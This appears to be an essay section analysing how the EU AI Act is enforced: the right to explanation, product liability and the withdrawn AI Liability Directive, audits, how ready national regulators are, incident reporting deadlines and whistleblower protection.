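Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant based on a ranking by a high-risk hiring tool. If she believes the decision harmed her fundamental rights, she can ask the employer what part the tool played and what the main elements of the decision were. She might learn that the tool gave her a low score for a gap in her work history. But she would not learn whether the tool gives low scores to mothers in general, which she would need to know to show discrimination. That evidence is in the vendor's test results, which Article 86 gives her no right to see.

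### Suing the provider

The revised Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, among other harms. If a guard broke a fan's wrist after a false alarm, the fan could sue the vendor, though the vendor would surely argue that the guard caused the injury. The rejected applicant could not sue under the directive, because neither discrimination nor a purely financial loss is enough by itself. She would have to rely on discrimination law, usually against the employer, or on her country's ordinary negligence rules.

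The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 was meant to help with negligence claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Opponents had argued that the new product rules made the proposal unnecessary. That is a fair point about physical injuries, but the product rules do not help people whom an AI system has unfairly turned down.

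A certificate helps a defendant only to a limited extent. Under the product liability rules, a court presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, but it does not presume that a product is free of defects because it passed an assessment. A defendant is not liable if complying with the law caused the defect, but a certificate does not show that. The certificate is more useful in a negligence case, because hiring a competent examiner is evidence of care. It loses most of that value if the vendor has since changed the software or ignored the examiner's conditions.

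An audit can also help the claimant. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, and can presume a defect if the vendor refuses. A judge may then see an audit report that the public could not read. The possibility of disclosure also gives vendors a reason to prefer auditors who write very little down.

In Burnat and Davidson's model, liability tied to the harm itself makes a vendor invest in safety even when nobody can verify its paperwork. This result depends on the vendor having to pay when harm occurs. Someone with a broken wrist knows she has been harmed and can look for the cause, but a job applicant who never got an interview usually doesn't know there is anything to sue over. The threat of liability is therefore weakest for the same systems that vendors assess on their own.

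### How ready the authorities are

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. Euronews (2025) reported in September that Ireland had designated about 15 and considered itself one of the few countries that were fully ready. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) found that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 countries. The Commission's page marks three of those entries, for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting a final national decision.

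An empty entry causes practical problems. Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* explains that the AI Office and other countries' regulators turn first to the contact point. A national authority that wants the AI Office to investigate a chatbot company must also send its request through the contact point, and may then wait up to four months to hear whether the office will act.

National supervision improved over the summer. Germany's Federal Network Agency took over supervising AI on 29 July 2026, almost a year late, and also became the central body for complaints, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. A week later, Denmark still had no national supervisor, so Danes had no national authority to complain to, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). In *Who Will Enforce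 the EU AI Act?*, Cabas Arráiz (2026) counted 41 market surveillance authorities across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway by September. Bulgaria was the only EU country whose arrangements were still undefined.

Those 41 are named in laws and decrees, but the count does not show how many of them employ anyone who can test a hiring tool. In *KI-MIG*, TÜV-Verband, the German testing industry's association, welcomed the choice of a single main regulator and called for capable market surveillance soon. Its members sell certification, which is worth more to customers if regulators punish companies that go without it, but the association is still right. About two-thirds of the countries that Cabas Arráiz mapped divide the work among existing regulators. This lets people who know medicine oversee medical AI, but each regulator then needs its own AI specialists. Schrepel (2026) argues in *One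 AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* that uneven enforcement now tests the single market more than differing national rules do.

No fine under the AI Act appears to have become public by early December 2026. Fines for high-risk systems were not yet possible, because the duties for those systems do not apply until December 2027. The lack of public fines for breaking the prohibitions is harder to explain, since these have been in force since February 2025, but it is probably partly because so many authorities started late. Euronews described the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October as the first enforcement test for general-purpose models.

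### Checks before sale or after it

Some regulators and scholars would focus mostly on checks after a product goes on sale. An auditor sees one version for a few weeks, while users discover faults that nobody thought to test for. French inspectors exposed the faults in PIP's breast implants after reports of ruptures, long after a notified body had approved them. The Act doesn't require an outsider to examine a hiring or credit tool before sale, so a later check by an authority will be the first independent one it gets.

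Incident reports are supposed to start such checks. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 if somebody has died, and within 2 if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The authority then has 7 days to take appropriate measures. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the incident's cause.

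The objection is that this process comes too late. If the provider takes its full 15 days, the authority takes its full seven, and the correction takes another 15 working days, about six weeks pass even if the investigation itself takes no time. A hiring tool that ranks 10,000 people a day would rank about 430,000 in those 43 days. The first 15 days also begin only when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and a biased ranking causes no crash or injury that would draw attention to it.

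Whistleblowers can disclose a problem before an auditor finds it or an incident report is filed. OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the breach from "a company blog post", as 高 reports. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report violations of the Act. But most leading developers are American, and EU law can do little for an engineer in California who loses her job for reporting a violation.

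How much to rely on later checks should depend on whether the harm is visible and reversible. False alarms at a stadium are visible, and an authority that reads the guards' log can have the threshold changed before the next match. Harm from hiring tools is harder to see, so later checks will do much less unless authorities run their own tests without waiting for complaints. If a model's weights can be downloaded, its dangerous abilities must be found before release, because the EU cannot recall the copies.
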